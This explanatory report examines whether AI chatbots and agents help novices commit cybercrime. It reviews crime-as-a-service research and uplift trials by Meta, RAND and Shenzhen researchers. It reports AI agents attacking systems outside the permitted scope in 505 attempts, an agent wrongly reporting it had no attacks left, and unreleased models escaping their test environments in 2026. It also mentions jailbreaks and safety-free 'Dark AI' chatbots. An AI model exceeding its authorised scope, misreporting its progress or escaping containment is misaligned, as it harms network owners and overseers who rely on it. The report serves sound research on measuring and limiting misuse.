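# Cybercrime tutoring by AI chatbots: what attackers could learn and how providers limit it

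## How people learn cybercrime and what a chatbot could add

Cybercrime is crime in which digital technology plays a significant part. The term covers break-ins to computer networks, the extortion that often follows, and a lot of ordinary online fraud. For decades, people learned to commit these crimes from one another, from written guides and videos, and by trial and error. In November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave anyone with a browser another source of instruction. ChatGPT is a chatbot, an AI system that answers in conversation and leaves the person to act. It can explain a piece of code line by line, find mistakes in it and suggest what to study next.

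Students, programmers and network security staff all have lawful reasons to ask for this kind of help. But it might also lead people to commit crimes they would otherwise have given up on, or make existing criminals more capable. How much it could do either depends on what cybercrime requires and how much of that a person can learn from explanations.

### What the work consists of

Lusthaus (2025), in *The Cybercrime Industry*, drew on seven years of fieldwork in 20 countries and on interviews with almost 250 law enforcement agents, security professionals and former offenders. He lists six common components of cybercrime for profit:

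- technical products and services, such as malware (harmful software)
- attacks and extortion, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays
- infrastructure, such as "bulletproof" hosting, where the provider shields criminal customers
- theft of data and identities
- scams
- cashing out, which means turning stolen balances or card numbers into money the criminal can spend

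Some cybercrime takes almost no computing skill. Online auction fraud involves selling nonexistent goods on a site such as eBay, and some forms of cashing out are no more technical. Few people do the whole job. Lusthaus describes a division of labour in which one person writes code, another spreads it, others sell the data or move the money, and somebody manages the enterprise, with accounting and marketing much as in a lawful business.

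Cybercriminals may know their partners only by a nickname. If a partner cheats, they cannot sue, and they cannot easily threaten someone they have never met. Lusthaus therefore treats reputation and enforcement as necessary for a cybercrime industry to exist. A newcomer has no reputation and no way to judge anyone else's.

A case from England illustrates the ordinary level of skill in cybercrime. In April 2020 a 17-year-old imitated a gift-voucher company's website and bought Google adverts that placed his copy above the real one. He took it down after a week, having made £6,000. Police later found 12,000 credit card numbers on his computer and 197 PayPal accounts that had received £323,000 between them. He had put £200,000 of that into cryptocurrency, and by the time of his trial his holdings were worth over £2 million. Although the police and the judge both called the fraud sophisticated,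 *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) describes it as run-of-the-mill, because imitating a website is fairly trivial, buying adverts is normal commerce, and opening many payment accounts is a standard criminal habit.

Collier and Clayton argue that nearly everyone involved has a reason to exaggerate how sophisticated cyberattacks are. Victims want to look unlucky rather than careless, police want to explain why they caught nobody, and security companies have products to sell. They accept that some attacks are sophisticated, such as the SolarWinds intrusion, which opened many thousands of corporate and government websites to a skilled group. But they think very few people can invent new methods, and that most of those who can work for states, universities or security firms. They attribute most of the direct, serious harm to people they call entrepreneurs, who fit tools built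 by others into a scam or a business. They base this judgement more on long observation of criminal forums and court cases than on a count of offences, so it is hard to put a number on "most".

### Renting the skill

The entrepreneurs can manage without much technical knowledge because they can buy or rent ready-made criminal tools and labour, a trade known as crime-as-a-service. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues trace how this trade developed, using interviews with people who run such services and an archive of forum posts.

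Their clearest example is the denial-of-service attack, which floods a website or a game player's connection with traffic until it fails. It became widely known as a protest tactic in which volunteers used their own computers to attack a target. Splinter groups then began using botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines, and botnet owners found they could sell spare capacity. This led to "booters", websites where customers pay for an attack. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, puts the skill barrier for these customers at "near zero".

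Zeus, a program for stealing from online bank accounts, appeared in 2007. Buyers at first paid several thousand dollars for a copy and then had to adapt it to a particular bank and spread it themselves. After its source code leaked, sellers could no longer make money from copies, so they offered to configure and maintain the program for a monthly fee.

The skill had moved to the supplier. Somebody still has to keep the servers running, replace those that hosting companies shut down, chase payments and help customers who can't use the product. Collier and colleagues found this work tedious and badly paid. A forum moderator might get $20 a month, and people burn out and leave.

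*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reports that early criminal tools were hard to use, and that a secondary market grew up in which buyers effectively paid for tuition in setting up and operating them. It then became more profitable for the makers to combine the tool and the help and sell a finished service, and this model became the dominant one. Most customers who had the choice bought the service rather than learn to do the work themselves.

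People who buy cybercrime services still have to find an honest seller in a market full of swindlers, afford the price, get what they bought to work and cash out the proceeds. Collier and colleagues sum these up as barriers of skill, trust and funding.

### How newcomers learned before chatbots

The National Crime Agency, which leads British policing of serious and organised crime, published *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* in 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. The report described how people aged 10 to 21 got started in cybercrime. The agency judged it "almost certain" that attacks for hire and step-by-step videos on social media had already lowered the barrier to entry, so a claim that chatbots lowered it would need evidence of a further drop.

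The usual route began with online games. An opponent knocked a young player offline with a booter, and the player found out how it happened, tried the same tool, and used it for revenge or to win. Many first learned to use the tools from video sites and only later talked to anyone on a forum. Some did not know they were breaking the law. BBC News' *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'* had reported similar findings from an earlier study by the agency, which cited free, simple tools and forums about cheating at games or modifying them. That study was based partly on a small number of interviews with people who had been arrested or cautioned.

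Of 67 young people in the denial-of-service incidents that the agency examined, eight (12%) went on to more serious cyber offences. The agency links progression to curiosity, growing skill and other people, and considers recognition and a sense of belonging likely to be key motives for those who continue. The figures cover only young people whom the authorities had noticed, so a person who learned quickly and kept quiet would be missing. The agency observed that its national cyber unit mostly identified low-skilled users of hired tools, while schools and local police were more likely to report young people who could break into a network.

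Forums give people much of their sense of belonging. Collier and colleagues describe them as places where people buy and sell, learn skills, find collaborators and pick up the group's customs. Hughes and colleagues compare the communities of the 1990s to a craft, with apprentices who began by running tools they did not understand. Such a person is called a "script kiddie" or "skid" in slang, or more plainly a novice, meaning someone with little or no security training.

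### What a tutor can supply

A chatbot can explain concepts and help find errors. Finding errors may matter more, because a beginner following a guide gets stuck when their own machine does not behave like the one in the video. A guide cannot answer a follow-up question, and people on a forum may respond with mockery. *Hacking with AI*, published in February 2024 by DFRLab, a research lab of the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, lists "operational instruction" among the capabilities of language models relevant to hacking. This means breaking a task into steps and offering options at each. A study plan does the same over months. A chatbot can also easily produce encouragement, which could help someone learning alone to keep going.

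The National Crime Agency says that the most sophisticated hacking forums are exclusively in Russian, and that this shuts out most British offenders. A chatbot can translate the posts, but it cannot give the reader the reputation that, according to Lusthaus, makes others willing to deal with a stranger.

Practical skill is also hard to teach. Collier and Clayton say that people who break into systems successfully, whether as criminals or as paid testers, rely on a wealth of tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to write down. A chatbot can set exercises, but the learner still has to do them. Language models also sometimes state false things fluently, and DFRLab points out that novices are poorly placed to notice. They do not know the subject well enough to tell when the tutor is wrong. How much this matters depends on how often models err, which has changed a good deal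 since DFRLab wrote.

A chatbot tutor can't provide the money needed to build what it teaches. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues analyse cybercrimes as start-ups, each with barriers to entry, ways to grow and limits to growth. A Light Blue Touchpaper post about that work noted that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital and has to fund new ideas from its own income, like a tech company with the finances "of an ice-cream stall".

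### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is the usual term for how much more a person achieves with AI than with the other resources they would have used, such as search engines, free courses, videos, forums and tools for hire. If 40 of 100 novices complete a task with a chatbot and 30 of 100 complete it with a search engine, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Demonstrating that a chatbot can explain an attack does not measure uplift unless somebody also checks what the same person could have found without it.

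DFRLab ran a small experiment in June 2023 that made this comparison. Four people, three of whom had never written code, worked through legal hacking games using either ChatGPT or a search engine and existing online material. Four people are too few to settle the matter, but the experiment addressed the right question, which many early accounts of experts coaxing code out of ChatGPT did not.

Success at a single task is also different from success at a crime, because an attack reaches its goal only if every step in a sequence, called the attack chain, succeeds. As an invented example, suppose a crime has three technical steps, at each of which a novice with a search engine succeeds half the time, and then a cashing-out step that succeeds one time in ten. If the steps are independent, the whole chain works about 1.3% of the time (0.5³ × 0.1). If a tutor raises the success rate of each technical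 step to 90%, the whole chain works about 7.3% of the time. That is nearly six times as many successful attempts, although the cashing-out step still keeps the overall rate below 10%.

Two changes to the example undo that result. If the novice can rent the technical steps from a service that already works 90% of the time, the starting point is 7.3% and the tutor adds nothing. And if cashing out depends on a limited number of people willing to let stolen money pass through their bank accounts, extra novices compete for the same helpers and the total number of crimes may hardly rise. Much of the disagreement about chatbots and cybercrime is about which of these versions is closest to the real cybercrime economy, and the answer probably differs between crimes such as ransomware and voucher fraud.

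### Teaching, doing and refusing

A chatbot that teaches adds to what a person knows, but a person who uses an agent may learn nothing, because an agent is an AI system that runs commands and carries out the task itself with limited human direction. Hughes and colleagues describe coding agents as working in a loop. The model produces an instruction, such as to read or change a file, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. The model uses that result to choose its next instruction, and the loop repeats until the task is finished.

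People very commonly ask a chatbot for code, paste it in and run it. This helps them act, but may not make them any better at programming. A novice who succeeds with a chatbot has therefore not necessarily learned anything. To test whether they had learned, researchers would need to give them a similar task without the chatbot.

Providers try to limit harmful help mainly through safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to do what it was trained not to do. People can also use open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run outside the maker's control.

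Refusal is difficult because security knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both attackers and defenders. Companies hire people to test their networks by breaking into them, and these testers need roughly the same skills as criminal intruders. DFRLab found that at most stages of an attack, the output that would help a hacker, such as a short script or the text of an email, closely resembles output for harmless tasks. Criminals also exploit this ambiguity. The National Crime Agency notes that sellers advertise denial-of-service tools as legal testing products. A model that answered every question with a possible criminal use would not hinder attackers, but refusing all such questions would make it useless to defenders.

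The technology has changed quickly enough that the date of any finding matters. Hughes and colleagues cover most of the following sequence.

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. Programmers took it up as a replacement for cheat sheets and question-and-answer sites, copying its code into their programs by hand.
- 2023: Sellers on criminal forums advertised "Dark AI" chatbots, supposedly free of safety limits. WormGPT was among the best known.
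- 2024: DFRLab reported in February that there was not yet evidence of language models completing several phases of an attack without human intervention.
- 2025: "Vibe coding", which means asking for software in plain language and paying little attention to the code that results, became a familiar practice. In November Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported what it called the first AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage campaign. Outside researchers questioned how much of it the AI had done alone.
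- 2026: From about January, coding with Claude spread rapidly through the software industry and the criminal underground. By August a few unreleased models had escaped the closed environments in which their developers were testing them.

### Four predictions

Researchers have made quite different predictions from these facts. More than one of the four below could be right, since which one holds may differ between petty fraud and network intrusion, or between the models of 2023 and those of 2026.

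**AI lowers the entry barrier.** *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) argues that ChatGPT drastically cuts the time a person needs to become a threat to an organisation, because writing malware and deceiving people effectively take skills that are slow to acquire. There is some support for this in recent history, since videos and hired tools had already had that effect in the National Crime Agency's judgement. Hughes and colleagues describe a mild version, which they call "vibercrime", in which more people enter but many run fragile programs they cannot understand or repair, and the criminal economy is organised much as before. If AI does lower the barrier, novices with a chatbot should complete tasks that similar novices with a search engine do not, and police should begin to meet offenders whose crimes are more advanced than their training would suggest.

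**AI mainly multiplies existing skill.** On this view, chatbots help people who already know what to ask for, can split a job into parts and can recognise a bad answer. Hughes and colleagues favour this reading of what offenders say on forums, and they see the same pattern among legitimate programmers. If it is right, experts should gain more than beginners from the same chatbot. The view is weakest in assuming that answers need expert checking. That expertise matters less as models become more reliable, so a result from 2023 or 2024 could be sound for its time but a poor guide to 2026.

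**AI matters little, because technical skill is not the bottleneck and learning is social.** Collier and Clayton argued before ChatGPT existed that technical skill rarely decides who succeeds, and that persistence, marketing and a workable scheme count for more. Hughes and colleagues add that newcomers value the company and shared identity, which a chatbot does not give them, as much as the knowledge. The two papers share an author, as do *Silicon den* and *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, so agreement among the four is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent teams. Lusthaus and the National Crime Agency, working separately, support parts of the argument.

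However, Collier and Clayton also report that criminal entrepreneurs drift towards crimes where tools and services have reduced the skill required, and that even minor inconveniences can hold a criminal business back. They point out that drug and cybercrime shops on the ordinary web far outnumber those on the dark web, which takes only slightly more effort to reach. If such small inconveniences matter that much, a tutor that removes them could matter too. A chatbot can also help just as easily with advertising copy, bookkeeping or replies to customers as with hacking, and on this theory those tasks are the real work of the business.

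**Agents could make learning unnecessary.** In 2024, DFRLab raised the possibility of "hacking bots" that carry out attacks from start to finish, and considered them separately from AI that helps human hackers. Hughes and colleagues describe the fullest version of this idea, which they call the "Stand-Alone Complex", in which agents fill the criminal roles that a person now has to hire or rent. The researchers use it as an upper limit for assessing the evidence, not as a forecast. Even in this scenario, they expect people to stay involved, partly because improvised systems break and rival operators would fight over the same hijacked machines and customers.

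The best argument that AI agents could replace tutoring may be the old market in customer assistance, where buyers stopped taking lessons once they could pay for the finished job. If agents repeat that pattern, investigators should find people with working attacks they cannot explain. A chatbot's refusal to teach would then offer little protection, because these offenders would never have needed the lesson.

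## Experiments with people: do chatbots help novices attack computer systems?

To measure uplift, researchers can give similar people the same practice attack, let only some of them use AI, and compare how many succeed. DFRLab did this with four people in 2023. Later studies had 62, 157 and 40 participants, enough to compare groups but not always enough to draw firm conclusions. In the 2024 and 2025 experiments, people who used chatbots did only slightly better than people who did not, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In 2026, an AI agent completed the exercises from one of these studies almost unaided.

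### Meta's volunteers in 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta tested its Llama 3 405B model on 62 of its own employees. Half were experts in offensive security, which means attacking systems to test them. The researchers counted the other 31 as novices, although they all had technical backgrounds and could already use a Linux terminal.

The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which people legally attack a practice system, traditionally to find a hidden piece of text. Each person spent an hour on one easy challenge with a search engine, then an hour on another with the search engine and the model. The model was unmoderated, so refusals should have had little effect. Participants used it through a chat window and copied text between that window and their own machine.

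Each challenge had four phases, from finding out what was running on the target to taking full control of it. The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, out of a possible 124. That is 22% more, but a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time even if the model had no effect (p = 0.34). No novice finished a challenge in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

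Everyone used the model second, a design flaw that a larger sample would not have fixed. Novices may have done better in the second hour because they had just practised for an hour, or worse because some sessions overran and people had meetings to go to. Nobody can say which effect was larger.

After the session, 22 of the 31 novices said they had learned faster with the model, and novices reported a significant drop in mental effort. But participants' opinions of the model had almost no correlation with how much it sped up their work (r below 0.2). A chatbot can evidently make hacking feel easier without making a beginner much better at it, so learners' praise for a chatbot's teaching is weak evidence of uplift.

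### The RAND trial

RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, ran a larger trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models. The trial involved 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, according to *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND randomly gave half of them access to AI and put the rest in control groups without it. Each person worked under only one condition, so the practice effect that complicated Meta's study could not favour either condition.

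The researchers sorted participants into skill tiers and mainly compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that participants used these models as chatbots and had eight hours for the challenges. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND counted how many people completed each of three attack chains.

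AI access generally had no statistically significant effect on whether participants in any skill tier completed a whole chain. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this "limited evidence" that novices gain more. If the true effect for novices were close to 18 points, a chatbot would produce one extra success for every five or six who tried, a substantial effect on an easy attack.

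The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every task. This is roughly what one would expect of a tutor, because a beginner needs to know what the tools are for and what to try first. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a similar benefit for one novice who practised on capture-the-flag challenges with an agent, and attributes it to "structured orientation", though a single case can only illustrate the idea.

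It is unclear how much of the onboarding gain came from skill and how much from motivation. People might keep some of any skill they gained after they lose access to the chatbot, which is a question for studies of students and competitors. The chatbot may also have motivated people to keep at the task without teaching them much. That persistence could still matter outside the laboratory, and Aguirre and colleagues advise company security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers.

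Among participants who completed a challenge, novices finished 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants finished 1.4 times faster. Neither speedup was statistically significant. Both are also hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If a chatbot enables some weaker novices to finish who would otherwise have given up, they will probably be slow, and including their times makes the AI group look slower even though the chatbot helped them most.

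Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse at least one query, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much help participants could get from models with safety training, whose refusals slowed them down. An unrestricted model might have helped more. The results cannot show how much of the low uplift came from the refusals and how much from the models' limits or the difficulty of the tasks.

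### What an insignificant result leaves open

Whether a gap is statistically significant depends on the number of people as well as on the size of the effect. The numbers in this example are invented. A trial has 40 novices in each group, and 30% of those without a chatbot complete an attack, against 48% of those with one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

0.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 40) = 0.18 ± 0.21

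or from about −3 to +39 percentage points. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference.

Because this interval includes zero, the researchers would have to report no statistically significant uplift. They could not conclude that chatbots do not help novices, because the interval also includes +39 points, which would raise novices' success rate from 30% to 69%. Even if the true gap were exactly 18 points, a trial of this size would reach significance less than 40% of the time. Raising that to 80%, a common target, would take about 110 novices in each group.

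Showing that novices gain more than skilled people is even harder. If the invented trial also had 40 technical participants per group, with success rates of 60% without AI and 65% with it, the novices' gain would be 13 percentage points larger than the technical participants' gain, but the interval around that difference would run from about −17 to +43 points. So a pattern like RAND's is only a weak reason to doubt that AI mainly multiplies existing skill. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) supports that view with data from a hacking competition in which elite teams gained the most, although those teams were not randomly assigned to use AI.

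The 18 points might also be too high, because RAND compared results on three chains and in more than one skill tier. When researchers make several noisy comparisons, luck tends to inflate the largest gap. However I read the arithmetic, a modest benefit, a large one or none at all would be unsurprising in a trial of this kind.

### Why early help can disappear by the end of the chain

Counting only completed attacks creates a second difficulty. In another invented example, an attack has four steps, which a novice passes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If the steps are independent, the novice completes the whole attack 1.2% of the time.

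| Invented case | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2% |
| Chatbot helps with the first step only | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| Chatbot helps with the last step only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 5.4% |
| Agent carries out every step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 66% |

Help with the first step nearly doubles the success rate, but a trial with 40 people in each group would be unlikely to detect it, because researchers should expect only about 0.5 completions without the chatbot and 0.9 with it. In most such trials, each group would have one finisher or none. A real benefit could have gone undetected for the same reason on RAND's harder chains, which almost nobody completed.

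Measuring each step separately makes an effect easier to detect. A rise from 50% to 90% on the first step is a gap of 40 points, and with 40 people per group its confidence interval is only about 18 points either side. RAND's question-by-question results may therefore be more informative about tutoring than its completion rates. They still need careful reading, because a gap measured as a share of everyone who started tends to shrink at later steps, which fewer people reach. In the example, it falls from 40 points after the first step to 16 after the second and 5 after the third, although the helped group remains 1.8 times as successful throughout.

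The table also shows why help matters more at a bottleneck. Raising the last step's success rate to 0.9 multiplies overall success by 4.5, because novices failed most often at that step. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future measurements concentrate on such steps, where a little uplift could quickly increase the number of successful attacks.

The agent's 66% comes from a different kind of change. The agent has no weak step, though it doesn't need to excel at any of them. A novice who gets good advice on three steps out of four still usually fails.

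### Trials age quickly

Even a large trial could produce results about models that people no longer use. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies in fields including biology, cybersecurity and education. The median study they discussed had 110 participants, so RAND's was fairly large for its kind. The researchers described recurring conflicts between the standard assumptions of a controlled trial and how AI systems behave.

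The most obvious conflict is that the models change rapidly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI measures task length by how long human experts would need. The newest models in RAND's trial dated from August 2025, and RAND published the results at the end of May 2026. At AISI's rate, task length would have doubled about twice in that time, so a reader on the day of publication could already use models that handle tasks about four times as long.

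In a 2025 biology trial, novices with AI did no better at a laboratory procedure than novices without it. One explanation was that such work depends on tacit knowledge. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that they had reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models gave better advice on the same matters. Tacit knowledge may still have been a barrier, but the 2025 models' wrong advice was part of the problem. Wrong advice is also a plausible explanation for some of the failures in RAND's trial, but confirming that would require checking its transcripts.

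Choosing a control group is also difficult, because the resources people would otherwise use now routinely include AI. A control group without AI can be used to measure what chatbots add to the older internet. For a company deciding whether to release a model, it matters more what the new model adds for people who already have last year's, and measuring that requires a control group with the older model. If people in the control group use AI when they should not, the measured gap between the groups will also be too small.

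Participants differ in how well they use AI, and this skill is changing over time. Someone who asks vague questions may get little from a model that would help a more practised user a lot. Researchers also cannot easily hide from participants whether they have a chatbot. Those without one may try less hard, and the resulting gap between the groups would look like uplift. This is a particular concern when motivation is one of the proposed explanations.

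The volunteers may not resemble criminals. Paskov and colleagues found that in most studies, researchers recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media and direct approaches. A person who gives up a day for a study has less at stake than someone hoping to make money, and less time to learn than a teenager who spends every evening on hacking for a year. An eight-hour trial can measure how much a chatbot helps with a task, but it hardly tests tutoring whose benefits would build up over months.

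### The same challenges, given to an agent

After the trial, RAND gave its challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. Sperisen and colleagues report that it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions with no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only to deal with processes that had stopped responding. People with chatbots had almost never completed some of these challenges in eight hours.

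This is much stronger evidence about what the software can do than about what a novice can do with it, because the people giving instructions were RAND researchers. A beginner might choose the wrong target, stop too soon or fail to notice a stuck process, but the instructions were so basic that these seem like fairly small obstacles. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that the attacks are now available to anyone who can install Claude Code, and they note that a chatbot can help with the installation.

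The time and cost figures are slightly less reliable because one model used progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. Restoring the target before every attempt would have prevented this. The reused progress does not explain away the overall result, since the earlier model still had to make that progress.

A more serious limitation of the comparison with the trial is that RAND changed both the model and how it was used, from 2025 chatbots to a 2026 agent. Some of the improvement must come from an agent's ability to run a command, read the error and try again without waiting for a person to copy text across. Some must come from better models. A trial in which novices used Opus 4.6 as a chatbot would help separate the two effects and provide better evidence about tutoring. The retest supports the prediction that agents could make learning unnecessary,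 but it doesn't show how well a 2026 model would teach.

### Experienced testers working with an agent

Yu, Zhang and colleagues in Shenzhen then ran a randomised study, *Beyond Automation* (2026), in which people worked alongside an AI agent. They recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means breaking into an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. They paired participants with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to AI. None of the participants was a novice, and even the least experienced pair had worked on real testing projects.

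Participants had eight hours to attack the same practice network and report what they found. The task had no single goal, unlike a capture-the-flag challenge. Participants knew a starting address and which systems they were allowed to test. One zone of the network faced the internet, and three internal zones lay behind a firewall. Those with AI used Claude Code with a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it would not repeatedly refuse authorised work. The others could not use any language model.

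Experts scored each verified weakness from 1 to 8 points for severity.

| Result | With AI (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Mean number of verified findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People with findings inside the internal network | 13 (65%) | 3 (15%) |
| People who tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 (75%) | 2 (10%) |

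In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher and had more findings. A result this lopsided would very rarely occur by chance (p < 0.001), which shows that a small trial can detect an effect if it is large and the participants are well matched. The AI use cost roughly $7 to $8 per participant, about 5% of each participant's fee. The experts in Meta's study two years earlier gained nothing from a chatbot, but this trial shows that experienced people can benefit from AI, at least in the form of an agent.

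Human skill still mattered. A participant without AI got the highest individual score, 158, and the group without AI found 16 weaknesses that the other group missed, including 11 of the more severe kinds. Yu and colleagues also let the agent work alone on the same network. It scored 76, higher than the average for the people it had assisted, but never got into the internal zones. It kept working on a website that offered no route further into the network, whereas one participant who had started on that site told the agent to move on and then got inside.

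In another case, the agent reported that it had run out of ways to attack. The participant told it to keep looking, and it eventually reached the internal network. A second participant received a similar report, accepted it and stopped. Experience may teach people when to disbelieve a tutor or an assistant. People who intervened more often tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.70), though a run that is going well may also give a person more occasions to intervene.

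Yu and colleagues made only one run without a person, with one model on one network, which is too little evidence to conclude that an agent needs an expert to get deep into a network. Stronger models might not get stuck. The study also had no beginners, so it cannot show whether a novice would have made the same useful corrections or simply accepted the agent's first answer.

The 20 participants with AI supervised the agent more than they studied, and all of them began by handing it the whole task. In a separate survey by Yu and colleagues of 159 penetration testers who used language models, only 8.8% relied mainly on a conversational tool such as ChatGPT, while 54.1% mainly used general coding agents. Most respondents were in mainland China, so habits may differ elsewhere.

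### Targets that nobody defends

In the Shenzhen study, participants with AI agents also made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 by those without AI, although four people accounted for most of the 505. Criminals have no permitted scope to respect, but each unnecessary attempt on a real company's network gives someone another chance to notice the intruder.

RAND's challenges used passive systems that could not detect an attack, so a clumsy attack earned the same result as a discreet one. On a watched network, staff or security software might detect the clumsy attack, cut off access and repair the weakness before the attacker got further. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want future tests to include active defenders. These tests would cost more to build, and their results would depend on how good the defenders were. Testing attackers alone also leaves out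 the help that defenders can get from AI.

Harder practice targets have not removed this limitation. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled broke into a well-secured simulated network without human help. The network's machines had automated protection, but as Zorz (2026) points out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, there was no security team to respond to the attack. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

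Some evidence suggests that AI models are still weak at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion. The model's predecessor scored 94% and 51%. Evasion, which undefended targets don't test, therefore hardly improved between the two models. A novice would be poorly equipped to make up for this weakness, because that requires knowing what a defender can see.

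Practice targets can also make attackers look less dangerous than they are. Participants have to attack the system the researchers provide, but a criminal can try many systems and needs only one to be weak. At the hypothetical success rate of 1.2%, someone who attacked 100 similar systems would have about a 70% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts were independent. A person working by hand might never attempt 100, but that is not many for an AI agent that costs a few dollars a run.

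Many real systems run old software and nobody monitors them, so an undefended practice target is not such an unrealistic model of them. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

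## Security students and competitors: does AI help build lasting skill?

Meta, RAND and the Shenzhen researchers all measured what people could do while using AI, but none of them tested participants afterwards without it to see what they had learned. The best available evidence on tutoring itself comes from people who study hacking lawfully, on university courses and in competitions. Many of them use AI for months rather than hours, and most presumably want to improve. The main studies of these learners also lack a test without AI, so the evidence about what people retain comes mostly from mathematics and programming.

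### Once the AI is gone

AI help can raise learners' results during practice and lower them later. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment in high school mathematics where access to a standard ChatGPT interface raised students' practice grades by 48%. They then did 17% worse in an exam without AI than students who had never had access. Students who used a version that gave hints also improved in practice, but did no worse in the exam.

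Experiments with adults have found that AI can either hurt or help learning. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who learned without it, and saved no significant amount of time. In a supervised experiment with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average learner to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later.

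In both experiments, people who asked the AI to explain things did better afterwards than those who had it do the work. They chose how to use it, so the keener learners may have asked for more explanations. The mathematics experiment is better evidence that the type of help matters, because the researchers decided which students got hints.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which some of the 354 participants had an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems and then lost it without warning. They did worse on the last three problems and gave up more readily than people who had worked alone throughout. RAND had suggested that AI motivates novices to carry on, but this result raises the possibility that the motivation disappears when the AI is removed. However, performance on three problems a few minutes later is a poor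 guide to what someone could do next month, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that such experiments do not by themselves establish lasting loss of skill.

Yao covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI and instead looked for a pattern of likely signs, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users who showed this pattern more strongly improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain for each standard deviation. Among recent entrants who had reached an elite contest that bans AI, a larger shift towards the pattern went with higher team scores, though the result was of borderline significance (p = 0.055). To explain the difference, Yao suggests that AI helps people who keep practising and holds back people who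 let it replace practice, and that the contest's qualifying rounds mostly admit the first group.

### A beginner with an agent

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* followed one of its two authors, an undergraduate, for almost a year. She had about six years of experience running and engineering computer systems but had never tried a capture-the-flag challenge. Using an agent framework called Cybersecurity AI (CAI), she solved four of five challenges from Austria's national competition. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 29 people who had attempted challenges from the same competition, though only four had tried each of the two hardest.

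The agent helped her most at the start. It outlined possible approaches, ordered the steps and suggested tools, which made the work less overwhelming. Before the study, she had not known where to begin.

The agent was less reliable later on. On one challenge it could not operate a debugging tool correctly, so she did part of the work by hand and took seven hours, while the other solvers averaged under two. On the challenge she failed, she spent ten hours trying about 20 strategies. Some of the agent's suggestions were generic or did not fit the task, and she relied on it more when she was repeatedly stuck. Her years in IT probably helped her notice bad advice.

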